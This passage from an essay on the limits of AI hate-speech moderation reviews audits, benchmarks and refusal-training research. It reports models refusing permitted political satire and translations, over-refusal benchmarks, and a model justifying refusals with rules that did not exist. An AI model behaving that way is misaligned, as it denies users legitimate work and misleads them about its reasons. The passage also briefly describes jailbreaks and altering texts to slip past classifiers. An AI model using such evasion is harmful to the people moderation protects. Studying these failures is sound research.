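In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues audited the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries based on four English datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts whose hate is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotype, code, irony or argument rather than slurs or open abuse. Many of the statements in ToxiGen are machine-generated. Each cell in the table gives the share of acceptable texts that a service wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful texts that it missed.

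| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / unclear |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

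(The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33.2%, but the accuracy published beside it implies about 54%.)

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in the two implicit datasets than in HateXplain, partly because of the thresholds used. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, but it scored a random hateful statement above a random acceptable one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

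The services also relied heavily on the names of groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews, although only half were hateful. In a second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of minorities with those of the corresponding majorities and changed nothing else in each sentence. Most minorities' names produced higher hate scores than their replacements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference averaged 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for "LGBTQ+". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

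The likely cause is the training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained the researchers' neutral names for minorities carried a hate speech label. A system trained on such data can get good results by treating the name itself as a warning sign, but it can then flag someone who is just describing their family.

In a third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues hid words from the services to measure how much each word contributed to a score, then categorised about 2,000 errors by hand. Plain descriptions and neutral mentions of a group made up from 22% of false positives for Perspective to 53% for Google. Counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9%, reclaimed slurs for up to 10% and dialect for 1% to 7%. These are shares of all errors, so a low figure may only mean that the datasets contain few such texts. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of false negatives.

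Most of the descriptions and neutral mentions could be understood without outside information, so the audit shows many cases where the services misclassified text that was clear on its own, but its support for premise 4 is more modest. The coders were unsure about 9% to 18% of the errors, sometimes because they needed more context. They also thought up to 13% of one service's false positives were in fact hateful, which fits the disagreement among annotators described earlier. The services may have improved since 2024.

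### Irony and coded words

"How lovely that the street is getting so diverse" can be sincere or sneering, depending on what the speaker believes. People usually infer this from the speaker's tone or other remarks. A chatbot reading text has no tone of voice to interpret, but it may have earlier messages from the same user.

People who recognise a remark as a joke can still disagree about whether joking makes it acceptable. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck for that reason, and one of the people they interviewed called it "a value judgment thing". The same difficulty appears in the students' project, where the students more often labelled jokes about groups normal or merely offensive, while models and crowd workers tended to label them hate speech. The students attribute this to the models' poor grasp of humour, but someone who understood the jokes could still agree with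 the models' labels.

Coded words depend on knowledge that a community shares. One post in the project complained that the 2017 white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, was a disappointment because only one person died. At the rally, a man drove a car into counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. The post also contained a far-right term that mocks Black victims of police violence. All three crowd workers labelled the post normal, but both students labelled it hate speech. In another case, both students labelled a post normal although it contained two ethnic slurs, which they may have overlooked.

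A large model can learn what happened in Charlottesville and what the term means, probably more reliably than a crowd worker paid per post. New codes are harder to recognize. In the audit, between 8% and 15% of misses involved an indirect or unfamiliar name for the targeted group. A model that can search the web may find a new term, but only after someone has explained it there.

### Hostile arguments in polite words

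The sentence "Groups that increase crime harm a community, and crime has risen here since these people arrived" contains no coded language or insult, but readers can conclude from it that the group should go.

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested in *SoftHateBench* whether moderation systems detect this sort of argument. They took 4,745 hateful posts, used a language model to extract each post's hostile conclusion, and generated a polite argument leading to it. They then made two subtler versions, one that replaced the group's name with a coded reference and one that omitted the name and turned the argument into a social media post with disclaimers and hints. Twelve systems judged all four versions. Three annotators also judged whether the hostile view was still recognisable in a sample of 500 arguments.

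| Version | Flagged, average of 12 systems | Flagged by GPT-5-mini | Hostility recognisable to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hateful post | 76.8% | 91.6% | not measured |
| Polite argument | 43.5% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Group's name in code | 32.9% | 49.4% | 76.0% |
| Veiled post without the name | 21.2% | 49.8% | 64.0% |

The decline is steep, but people recognised the hostility in only 64% of the veiled posts (last column), so it would be unreasonable to expect a filter to flag more. GPT-5-mini was 14 points below that figure, and the average system was about 43 points below it.

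Su and colleagues also tried supplying the step that the argument leaves unsaid, such as the claim that the group harms the community. One small model, Qwen3-4B, then flagged 92.4% of the veiled posts, up from 23.0%. They conclude that models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. This may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the added step is often an open accusation against the group and could trigger a flag by itself. The main test also contained no acceptable arguments, so a system that flagged every text would have scored 100%.

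The polite argument doesn't say what its writer wants done. A criminologist might write a similar sentence about crime in a report that recommends youth clubs. A chatbot can often find out what the writer wants, since a user who asks for the argument will usually go on to ask for the rest of the essay. The systems did worst on politics and social class, followed by gender and sexuality, where the hostility often took the form of a policy proposal. In those areas, knowing the writer's conclusion may not settle the dispute, because people can still disagree about whether it is hateful to want less immigration.

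Models can also mistake a political opinion for hate speech. In the students' project, one post complained that young white people had learned to blame white people for all the world's evil. Every human annotator labeled it normal, but Claude and Grok both labeled it hate speech against white people. Training a model to be more sensitive to hidden hostility could easily produce more results like this.

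### The same question in another language

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck's tests to four Southeast Asian languages. The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall, here scored out of 100. The twelve models tested, all now old, averaged 77.6 for Vietnamese, 74.2 for Indonesian, 71.3 for Thai and 66.7 for Tagalog. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored between 80 and 89.

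More data would clearly help. Pangea, a model whose multilingual training had left out Tagalog, improved its score in that language from 53.8 to 67.8 after training on 5,000 labelled examples. Counter-speech was among the weakest areas in every language, and several types of model still performed worse than chance on it after extra training. A company should not assume that whatever recent models have learned about counter-speech in English carries over to other languages.

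Even accurate translation does not supply everything. Local experts used each country's laws to help draw up its list of protected groups. The lists for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV, Thailand's includes vulnerable workers, and Indonesia's leaves out disability. Ng and colleagues also dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs because the languages had no such slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), an earlier adaptation to ten languages, omits these tests for a similar reason, so one of the hardest problems in English goes untested in these languages.

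ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 with eight questions related to the war in Iran, in English and in Persian. When asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini consistently described the word as antisemitic in English. In Persian, it mostly discussed national interests and geopolitical strategy, and rarely mentioned antisemitism. When asked whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok firmly rejected the idea in English, but one of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

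According to ADL, the Persian equivalent of "Jewlike" is a common adjective that people understand as derogatory but use without much thought. ADL also says that models learn from Persian texts that repeat the word more often than they criticise it. The missing fact is the word's history, which Gemini evidently had, since it used it in English, so this gap looks fixable. It is less clear whether a chatbot should comment on a common adjective every time a Persian speaker uses it. ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, although native speakers reviewed its questions and findings.

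ADL announced in its press release of 8 July, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), that the chatbots failed "without exception", a rather strong claim for the method. The researchers compared the answers by reading them, mostly in machine translation, without scoring them, and a native speaker checked 20. They report 800 answers, although asking four models eight questions ten times each in two languages would produce 640. The examples are still striking enough to suggest that a safeguard tested only in English will be weaker in other languages.

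### Pictures and video

A caption that reads "Time to take out the rubbish" and a photograph of people leaving a mosque are each harmless alone but hateful together. Separate classifiers for text and images will both pass the post because each checks only half of it. A model that examines both together has all the information needed, so this is largely an engineering problem. Video is harder because a sneer, a piece of music or a cut to another scene can change the meaning of a sentence, but that information is also in the file.

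An image generator may only ever receive half. A user can ask for the photograph of the mosque and add the caption at home.

### How much would more context settle?

A sceptic can reply that premise 4 describes old filters that received one sentence at a time. A current chatbot may have the whole conversation, the user's working document and notes from last month, and it can search the web or ask the user a question. *The unappreciated role of intent* recommends giving detection models much of this context, including a user's past interactions, and cites research in which context substantially improved accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which information about the sender and the situation improved moderation.

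The reply succeeds for a large share of the cases, because a good enough system can look up facts that somebody has recorded, such as what a coded word means, what happened at a rally, what an earlier message said or which picture accompanies a caption. Premise 4 is therefore narrower than it first seems, but it still covers the user's intentions, facts about the user that a company should perhaps not collect, and what people later do with an answer.

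Many rules depend on intention. TikTok's definition of hate speech, as quoted in *The unappreciated role of intent*, covered content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group. With a chatbot, the relevant intention is usually the user's, and the chatbot can ask about it. The same article suggests that platforms ask people to state their purpose before they post, partly because the question may make them reconsider. Asking might work well with someone who is angry, but someone acting on a plan will give whatever answer gets them what they want.

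Suppose 100 users ask for a monologue by a racist character, and all of them say, with equally convincing details, that it is for a novel. Ninety-five are telling the truth and five want to print it as a leaflet. A system that grants every request makes 5 mistakes, one that refuses every request makes 95, and one that refuses a random half makes about 50. If nothing in the conversations distinguishes the two groups, no improvement in the model can bring the number below 5. Someone also has to decide whether enabling 5 leaflets is worse than refusing 95 novelists, which is the value judgement in premise 3.

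A longer record of each user's conversations might reveal the difference, for instance if one of the five had asked about cheap printing and the addresses of mosques. But to find such clues, a company would have to keep and search everyone's conversations, including those of the ninety-five. To recognize a reclaimed slur for gay men, it would also need to know whether the user is gay, and a record of users' sexual orientation could endanger people in countries where homosexuality is a crime. If the company let users opt out, those who valued their privacy most would face the strictest moderation.

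Even an honest user cannot know how other people will use a chatbot's answer. A teacher may request a translation of a Nazi pamphlet for a lesson, and a pupil may photograph the page and post it without the teacher's explanation. A friend may forward an affectionate joke from a private chat to people who take it differently. No system can detect these uses when the chatbot writes the answer, because they have not happened yet. The chatbot can add notes to the translation, but the pupil can crop them out. A company can estimate how often people misuse such translations, but it still has to decide how much misuse to accept so that teachers can have them.

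## Refusal training: what it settles and what it leaves open

A company that wants its chatbot to translate existing Nazi pamphlets for history teachers, but not to write new ones, has to get the model to treat the two requests differently. Refusal training changes the model itself, so the model may never write a hateful text for an output classifier to check. Developers combine several training methods, and in each one people make choices that the finished model then applies to every user.

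### How developers teach a model to refuse

Chu and colleagues list supervised fine-tuning, human feedback, rule-based rewards and red-teaming among the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, writers compose example requests and the answers the company wants, and training makes those answers more likely. If 500 examples decline requests for racist jokes, the model learns to decline similar requests, including many that nobody thought of. Gaps in the examples also affect what it learns. If they include no ethnic joke that the company considers acceptable, the model may decline every ethnic joke.

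Developers then collect comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict their choices. In the standard formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

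Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a polite refusal to a mild joke about thrifty Scots. The reward model fits their choices best if it scores the refusal about 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The chatbot then practises on many requests, and training pushes it towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot started out equally likely to refuse or to joke, the best balance between score and penalty is

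refusals / jokes = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. A 60–40 split among annotators has become a chatbot that refuses 98% of the time. Real training is messier, but the formula shows how a narrow majority can turn into a nearly uniform rule. The developer chose the annotators, and also chose β.

Annotators sometimes reward things the company never wanted, such as a lecture on tolerance. Rule-based rewards give the developer finer control. Someone has to write a list of short statements and set the points for each, and a grading model then checks every answer against the list. If a user asks for a racist joke, an answer might earn 2 points for declining, lose 1 for lecturing the user and lose 5 for repeating a stereotype. A short refusal would then score 2, and a refusal with a lecture would score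 1.

Newer models can reason in writing before they answer, so developers also train them to recall the company's policy and work out how it applies. OpenAI says this reasoning helps its models follow specific guidelines. It lets a model handle requests unlike its training examples, but the results still depend on who wrote the policy and who decided which interpretations to reward.

Early chatbots mostly either complied or refused. OpenAI has since trained its models to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as the company's policy permits. A novelist who asks for a fascist politician's speech might receive a description of the hall and the crowd's reaction, with two or three lines of the speech itself. That is usually more useful than a refusal, but someone still has to decide how much of the speech to allow, and the novelist may not notice that anything was left out.

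In red-teaming, people or other models look for requests that the model should refuse but doesn't, and developers add these failures to the next round of training. Testers mostly find the kinds of failure they look for.

### A large drop in hateful answers

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HATEBENCH*, measured how much hate speech chatbots would write on request. They used six prompts about each of 34 identity groups, three asking for something negative and three for something positive or neutral. They gave each model every prompt nine times: three times unaltered and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Three of the researchers labelled the answers using the UN's definition of hate speech. GPT-3.5 wrote hateful text in 1,079 of 1,836 attempts.

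*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen et al., September 2026) repeated the experiment with the same six models and three newer ones, producing 16,524 samples.

| Model | Hateful, 2025 study | Hateful, 2026 | Acceptable, 2026 | Declined, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 338 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 699 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 761 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 852 | 111 |
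| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 971 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 1,070 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0 | 315 | 1,521 |
| GPT-OSS | not included | 0 | 316 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | not included | 1,253 | 577 | 6 |

None of the 3,672 answers from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS was hateful, although both are small models and two thirds of the requests contained a jailbreak. This is strong evidence for the view that engineering will solve most of the problem. Refusal training can evidently work very well for plain requests for abuse like these, where nearly everyone agrees on what the model should do.

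The many refusals do not show that these models are too cautious. Of the 1,836 requests each model received, 1,224 contained a jailbreak and another 306 openly asked for something negative. The remaining 306 were plain requests for positive or neutral text, and the two models gave 315 and 316 acceptable answers in total. The published totals don't show which requests they answered, but the close match suggests that they answered nearly all the plain, harmless ones and refused nearly everything else. Some of what they refused was a harmless request inside a jailbreak, but those refusals are easy to defend because a jailbreak is an instruction to ignore the model's rules.

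Both jailbreaks were already public, so OpenAI had time to train against them, and the zeros are weak evidence about newer ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had high refusal rates even against an attacker whose prompts were kept out of training, but that test covered biological, violent and cybersecurity requests rather than hate speech.

The labels are less certain than they look in the table. Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 answers by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini and checked 900 of its labels. These matched human labels 87.6% of the time. GPT-5-mini labelled 58 acceptable answers hateful and only 19 hateful answers acceptable, so the counts of hateful answers are probably somewhat too high. That may explain part of the rise for OPT, from 310 hateful answers to 742, since both studies used the same version of the model and GPT-5-mini's labels differed from human ones on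 36% of the OPT answers checked. For GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, the labels matched on all of the 200 answers checked, so the zeros for those models look reliable.

Mistral-Instruct's 1,253 hateful answers probably reflect Mistral's choice more than a technical limit. Mistral released this small model in 2024 as a demonstration and stated that it had no moderation mechanisms. Even when a developer trains an openly released model to refuse, as with GPT-OSS, users can undo that training by altering the model.

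Refusal is more valuable because classifiers are poor at stopping people who try to evade them. When Shen and colleagues altered hateful texts to get them past three widely used classifiers, the most effective method succeeded about 97% of the time. Becker and colleagues found that the original sample included some borderline texts that were easy to get past the classifiers. With a new random sample, success rates fell by about 6 percentage points on average, but the ranking of the methods barely changed. OpenAI's newer classifier was only slightly harder to evade than the old one. Some altered texts were no longer hateful, so not every success would have been useful to an attacker.

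The classifiers had trouble with unaltered text too. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its acceptable answers, often in praise of a group, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective's accuracy on acceptable answers was 0.815 for GPT-3.5 and 0.463 for GPT-4. A model that has learned not to demean anyone may still produce vulgar text, which a classifier will block if it treats vulgarity as a sign of hate.

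### When the grader and the policy disagree

Developers test their models on harder material than HateBench's short prompts. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a test set of long conversations in several languages, and it uses a grading model to check whether the answers break its policy. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a fifth of ordinary answers about hate break that policy.

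On the hate portion, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.740 in August 2025 and 0.806 in October, and the fast version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.897, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1. In December, OpenAI reported a score of 0.802 for the fast version of GPT-5.2. Small differences mean little, because GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.839 in one system card and 0.824 in the next, although the model had not changed. The drop from 0.897 to 0.802 is larger, which suggests that new versions do not necessarily improve on earlier ones.

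GPT-5.5 scored 0.868. OpenAI investigated and found that the grading model had marked it down for translating text containing disallowed content, although OpenAI's policies allow such translations. The score alone did not show this. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor on almost every safety test. It scored slightly lower on hateful requests that combine text and images, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers its successor.

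Chu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a model with human ethics should refuse to translate material that could harm the public, as they say a professional translator would. They had nine models perform nine harmless tasks on 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, and counted any output that was still harmful as a failure.

By their measure, hate was the best-protected category. A hateful text led to harmful output in an average of 0.88 of the nine tasks, compared with 4.81 for graphic violence. Across all categories, 51% of translations were harmful, compared with only 7% of responses when a model had to write new posts on the same topic. Training had evidently made the models much less likely to compose harmful material than to pass it on.

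Whether that is a fault depends on what one thinks a translator is for. Chu and colleagues are most convincing on texts such as weapon instructions, which are dangerous in any language. But people who want to study, expose or prosecute a hateful pamphlet need to know exactly what it says. Llama 3 did best in the experiment, producing harmful output on an average of about 0.02 of nine tasks per hateful text, but a history teacher would hardly ever get a faithful translation from it. GPT-5.2, which averaged 1.38, would provide one more often. GPT-5.2 also did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo across all categories, and Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always safer. OpenAI could describe the same change as progress towards its policy.

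The figures are approximate. An unrestricted model wrote the harmful texts, and OpenAI's moderation model judged the answers with about 80% accuracy. More accurate labels would make the figures more precise, but they would not settle whether translating a hateful text counts as a failure.

### Refusing what the policy allows

Researchers became interested in over-refusal when early chatbots began declining obviously innocent requests. XSTest (2023) has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process or one about discrimination against an invented group. Llama 2, running with Meta's original system prompt, refused 38% of them outright. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts, mostly written by a language model. In both tests, some models appeared safe largely because they refused many prompts. On OR-Bench, models that refused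 more of the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones.

Both tests are now mostly of historical interest. Developers routinely measure unsafe output and over-refusal together, as OpenAI does in its standard evaluations. GPT-6 Astra improved on both and adds fewer judgmental caveats than GPT-5.6. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly ever over-refused in Anthropic's tests. The crude trade-off OR-Bench found between the two errors has clearly weakened.

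Tests for excessive refusal, such as XSTest, need prompts that somebody has already sorted into harmless and harmful. A model can pass XSTest and still refuse every joke about thrifty Scots, if the test includes no such jokes or if the developer's policy counts them as demeaning. A low average refusal rate can also hide frequent refusals for some users. A forum moderator who works with slurs, for example, may meet several a day.

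### Criticising a king

Models can also refuse requests for speech that is not hateful under any of the main definitions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, examined this for political criticism. In March, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no laws against such criticism or hardly enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the first five places and 14% of requests about the other five.

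The requests were in English and came from Australia, so no local law gave the models a reason to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received five requests for a flyer against each leader. It wrote every flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles but refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, the Thai king or the Saudi crown prince. In one refusal, it wrote that it could not criticise the crown prince "or any other specific political leader". The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and found no sign that the rules the models cited existed.

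Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones, whereas Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. A large difference in refusal rates between the two groups is therefore avoidable.

The cause is much less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. If models had only learned each country's laws, they should have treated Taiwan like Japan, so the refusals look more like caution about a sensitive subject than compliance with a law. Models may also have learned to refuse requests that could endanger the user, which would make sense if the user were in Bangkok. A warning about Thai law would protect such a user while restricting them less than a refusal.

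Ten places and two kinds of request are a small basis for a general claim, and the pattern did not hold for every kind of request the Board tried. For both groups of countries, models refused to give a political opinion 41% of the time and refused requests that justified or satirised violence more than 90% of the time. The test also bypassed the consumer chatbots, so their users may see different results.

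These results complicate premise 2, that a trained system takes its boundary from labels or rules that someone chose. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic or Google decided that the Thai king should have more protection than the British one. The pattern could have come from news articles, from annotators' nervousness or from examples about harassment that generalised too far. The people who wrote and labelled that material may not have been choosing a rule about kings either. A developer that wants its chatbot to follow a chosen boundary therefore has to look for boundaries the chatbot learned by accident.

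### Place and language

The same model may also behave differently depending on its users' location and language. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 answers from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions, 13 languages and 12 countries. The models all date from spring 2025 or earlier.

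Lipphardt and colleagues distinguish hard moderation, which is an outright refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasion, long disclaimers and changes of subject. For hate speech, the rates were 8.5% hard and 52.5% soft. The soft rate also includes reasoned disagreement, so it does not mean that models dodged half the statements. When a model strongly disagreed with a claim that gay people were a burden on society and gave reasons, they counted the response as soft moderation. Many people would call that a good answer, but a model that simply agreed would have a lower moderation rate.

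The differences between countries are also hard to interpret because some models were not available everywhere. Russia had the highest average moderation rate, at 33.0% compared with 29.8% overall, but OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there. These included GPT-4.1, which moderated least of all the models tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated most, was available. The Russian average could therefore be high even if every model moderated at the same rate in Russia as elsewhere.

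Comparisons within one model are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its answers about German politics when the questions came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and 29% when they came from Brazil. Lipphardt and colleagues did not repeat each question to average out random variation, but the gap between India and Brazil is too large to be chance alone. They did not establish its cause. Differences in national law would not explain why questions from India got the most guarded answers about German politics, although they might give a company good reasons to vary its answers by country, since German law forbids some things that Brazilian law allows.

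Moderation also varied by language, from 22.4% in Portuguese to 33.8% in Zulu. German had the most outright refusals, at 13.3%. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on little Zulu and so responded cautiously. Misunderstood prompts may also have raised the Zulu rate, because the study counted irrelevant answers and requests for clarification as soft moderation. In either case, Zulu speakers get less help, but the remedy is more Zulu training data, which doesn't require settling a philosophical dispute.

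### Four people, one message

More training data would not help with a message such as "Translate this leaflet into English and keep the tone," because people with different purposes can send the same request. Suppose the leaflet is a page of abuse about Roma families. A novelist may want the translation for a scene set in the 1930s, a forum moderator may have received a complaint about the leaflet, a historian may be writing about its author, and a harasser may want to put it through a neighbour's door.

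| The chatbot's response | Novelist | Moderator | Historian | Harasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | Has to look elsewhere |
| Summarises it, with a warning | Loses the tone | Can probably rule on the complaint | Loses the wording | Gets little of use |
| Translates it in full | Gets what the scene needs | Can rule on the complaint | Can quote it | Gets a leaflet to deliver |

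No response gives the novelist and the historian what they need while denying it to the harasser, because the exact words they need are also what make the translation useful to the harasser. The safe completion in the middle row is an improvement for the moderator, but only because moderators can often do without the exact words.

There is a good case for translating the leaflet anyway, because refusing would prevent little harm. The harasser could use an ordinary translation program or write something just as cruel without help. Instructions for a weapon are different, because getting them may be the hard part of doing harm. The argument is weaker when someone wants text in bulk. Shen and colleagues recall that bots running GPT-4chan posted 15,000 messages in one day, around a tenth of everything on the board. But a limit on volume addresses that problem more directly than refusing to translate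 a single leaflet.

A developer can also draw more than one boundary. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as high risk, and separate limits to users it believes are under 18. Those limits mainly concern matters other than hate speech, but the same technique could give a moderation company a looser boundary than a homework app. The operator can do something similar with a system prompt, although a bad prompt can undo good training, as happened with xAI's Grok. These arrangements work when a contract or an account shows what a person does for a living. They would help the forum moderator, and perhaps a historian with a university account. The novelist and the harasser probably both have ordinary accounts, so they would still get the same answer.

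## Giving the model a written policy to apply

Refusal training puts a developer's rules inside the model, where nobody can read them and changing one requires more training. A developer can instead keep the rules in a document and have a model consult it before each decision. A company that decides to add caste as a protected characteristic, or to exempt translations for historians, then only has to edit a paragraph.

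Giving the model a written policy is the strongest technical reply to premise 5, that written rules leave cases open. Moderators may interpret the same rule differently, but a single model could apply it the same way every time. When a case was unclear, the company could add a sentence to the policy to settle it.

### How a policy becomes a verdict

A traditional classifier learns a policy indirectly from labelled examples, without being given the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take the policy as input along with the text, as ShieldGemma does, and also produce a written explanation of their verdicts. The developer can supply any policy, so a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating. If the verdicts look wrong, the developer can read the explanations, reword the policy and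 try again.

The models still learned from people how to interpret policies. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind them by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, so it probably reads a vague clause much as those experts would. This kind of reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of OpenAI's in some launches. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate than these models.

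*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) speeds up moderation by using the policy only during training. Language models turn each rule into realistic user requests, write some answers that obey the rule and others that break it, and score every answer from 1 to 5. A small filter then learns to predict a separate score for each rule, and the developer can set a threshold for each. The filter runs 5 to 100 times faster than models that reread the policy for every text, but adding a rule requires new examples and more training. Its scores agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with one another. That test used four policies, covering content for children under 13, vegan diets, cultural norms and medical advice, so the result may not hold for hate speech.

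*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) splits the decision about whether a text is hate speech into ten yes-or-no questions. These include whether the text targets people for a protected characteristic, contains a slur, calls for exclusion or threatens harm, and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. A language model answers each question separately, without seeing its other answers, and is never asked for the final verdict. A decision tree, which works like a flow chart, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

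### One sentence, two checklists

Suppose someone writes, "We should not let any more Ruritanians into this country." A company uses a three-question checklist and treats a text as hateful if all three answers are yes. A second version of the checklist adds an exception to the last question.

| Question | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence about people with a protected characteristic? | Yes, nationality | Yes, nationality |
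| Does the writer endorse the message? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it call for excluding the group (second version: other than through immigration policy)? | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Hateful | Acceptable |

The model read the sentence correctly both times. The verdict changed because whoever wrote the checklist added an exception, similar to one in Meta's rules that allows criticism of immigration policy. Someone who regards the sentence as contempt for a nationality would leave the exception out. With the checklist, both sides can at least see that they agree on two questions and disagree on the third.

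The classification also depends on the rule for combining the answers. If two yeses were enough, the sentence would be hateful under both versions. Girón and colleagues chose not to set a fixed rule, because it would impose one definition of hate speech on datasets that use different ones. Their tree instead learns from each dataset's labels which answers should count. This makes the method adaptable, but it also reintroduces the annotators' boundary, as premise 2 would predict.

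### How well models follow the text

Checklists seem to help. Girón and colleagues tested eight open models on five datasets, comparing the checklist with asking directly whether a text was hate speech. The table gives the results for Mistral 24B as ROC AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For each dataset, the tree was trained only on other datasets.

| Dataset | Direct question | Checklist |
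|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.877 | 0.956 |
| Stormfront | 0.815 | 0.921 |
| ETHOS | 0.834 | 0.912 |
| HateXplain | 0.625 | 0.802 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.686 | 0.796 |

The comparison somewhat favours the checklist, because its questions came with worked examples and its decision tree had learned from labelled data, while the direct question had neither. The smallest model gained little from the checklist and did worse on two datasets.

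Conventional training on labelled examples still did better on new texts from the same dataset, but its results were less stable on other datasets. When trained conventionally on HateXplain, Mistral 24B averaged 0.658 on the other four datasets, compared with 0.901 for the checklist, which was the checklist's largest lead. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the conventional method was slightly ahead, 0.910 to 0.897.

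One post that used a slur for Black people and called them dirty was hateful according to the checklist but not according to its label in the dataset. Girón and colleagues call the label a clear mistake. However, the post's grammar is typical of African American English, in which speakers often use that word casually for men in general, so the annotators who chose the label may have been right. Because the checklist records every answer, a critic can point to the ones that seem wrong, such as the answer that the post was dehumanising. But the policy's author would still have to decide how to treat the word.

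A model given a written definition may still fail to apply it correctly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, giving them the same IHRA definition that annotators had used to label the tweets. About 17% of the tweets were antisemitic. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.66 out of 1 when each tweet was classified by majority vote over 30 runs. If precision and recall were equal, that score would mean that about a third of the tweets the model flagged were not antisemitic and that it missed about a third of those that were.

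Adding the IHRA's examples did not reliably help and made two models worse. The most successful prompt took the models through five steps, such as looking for sarcasm and judging whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. Patel and colleagues then removed one step at a time. Most models seemed to do slightly better without the step that told them to compare the tweet with the definition. The models may have been relying on a general idea of antisemitism rather than the IHRA's wording.

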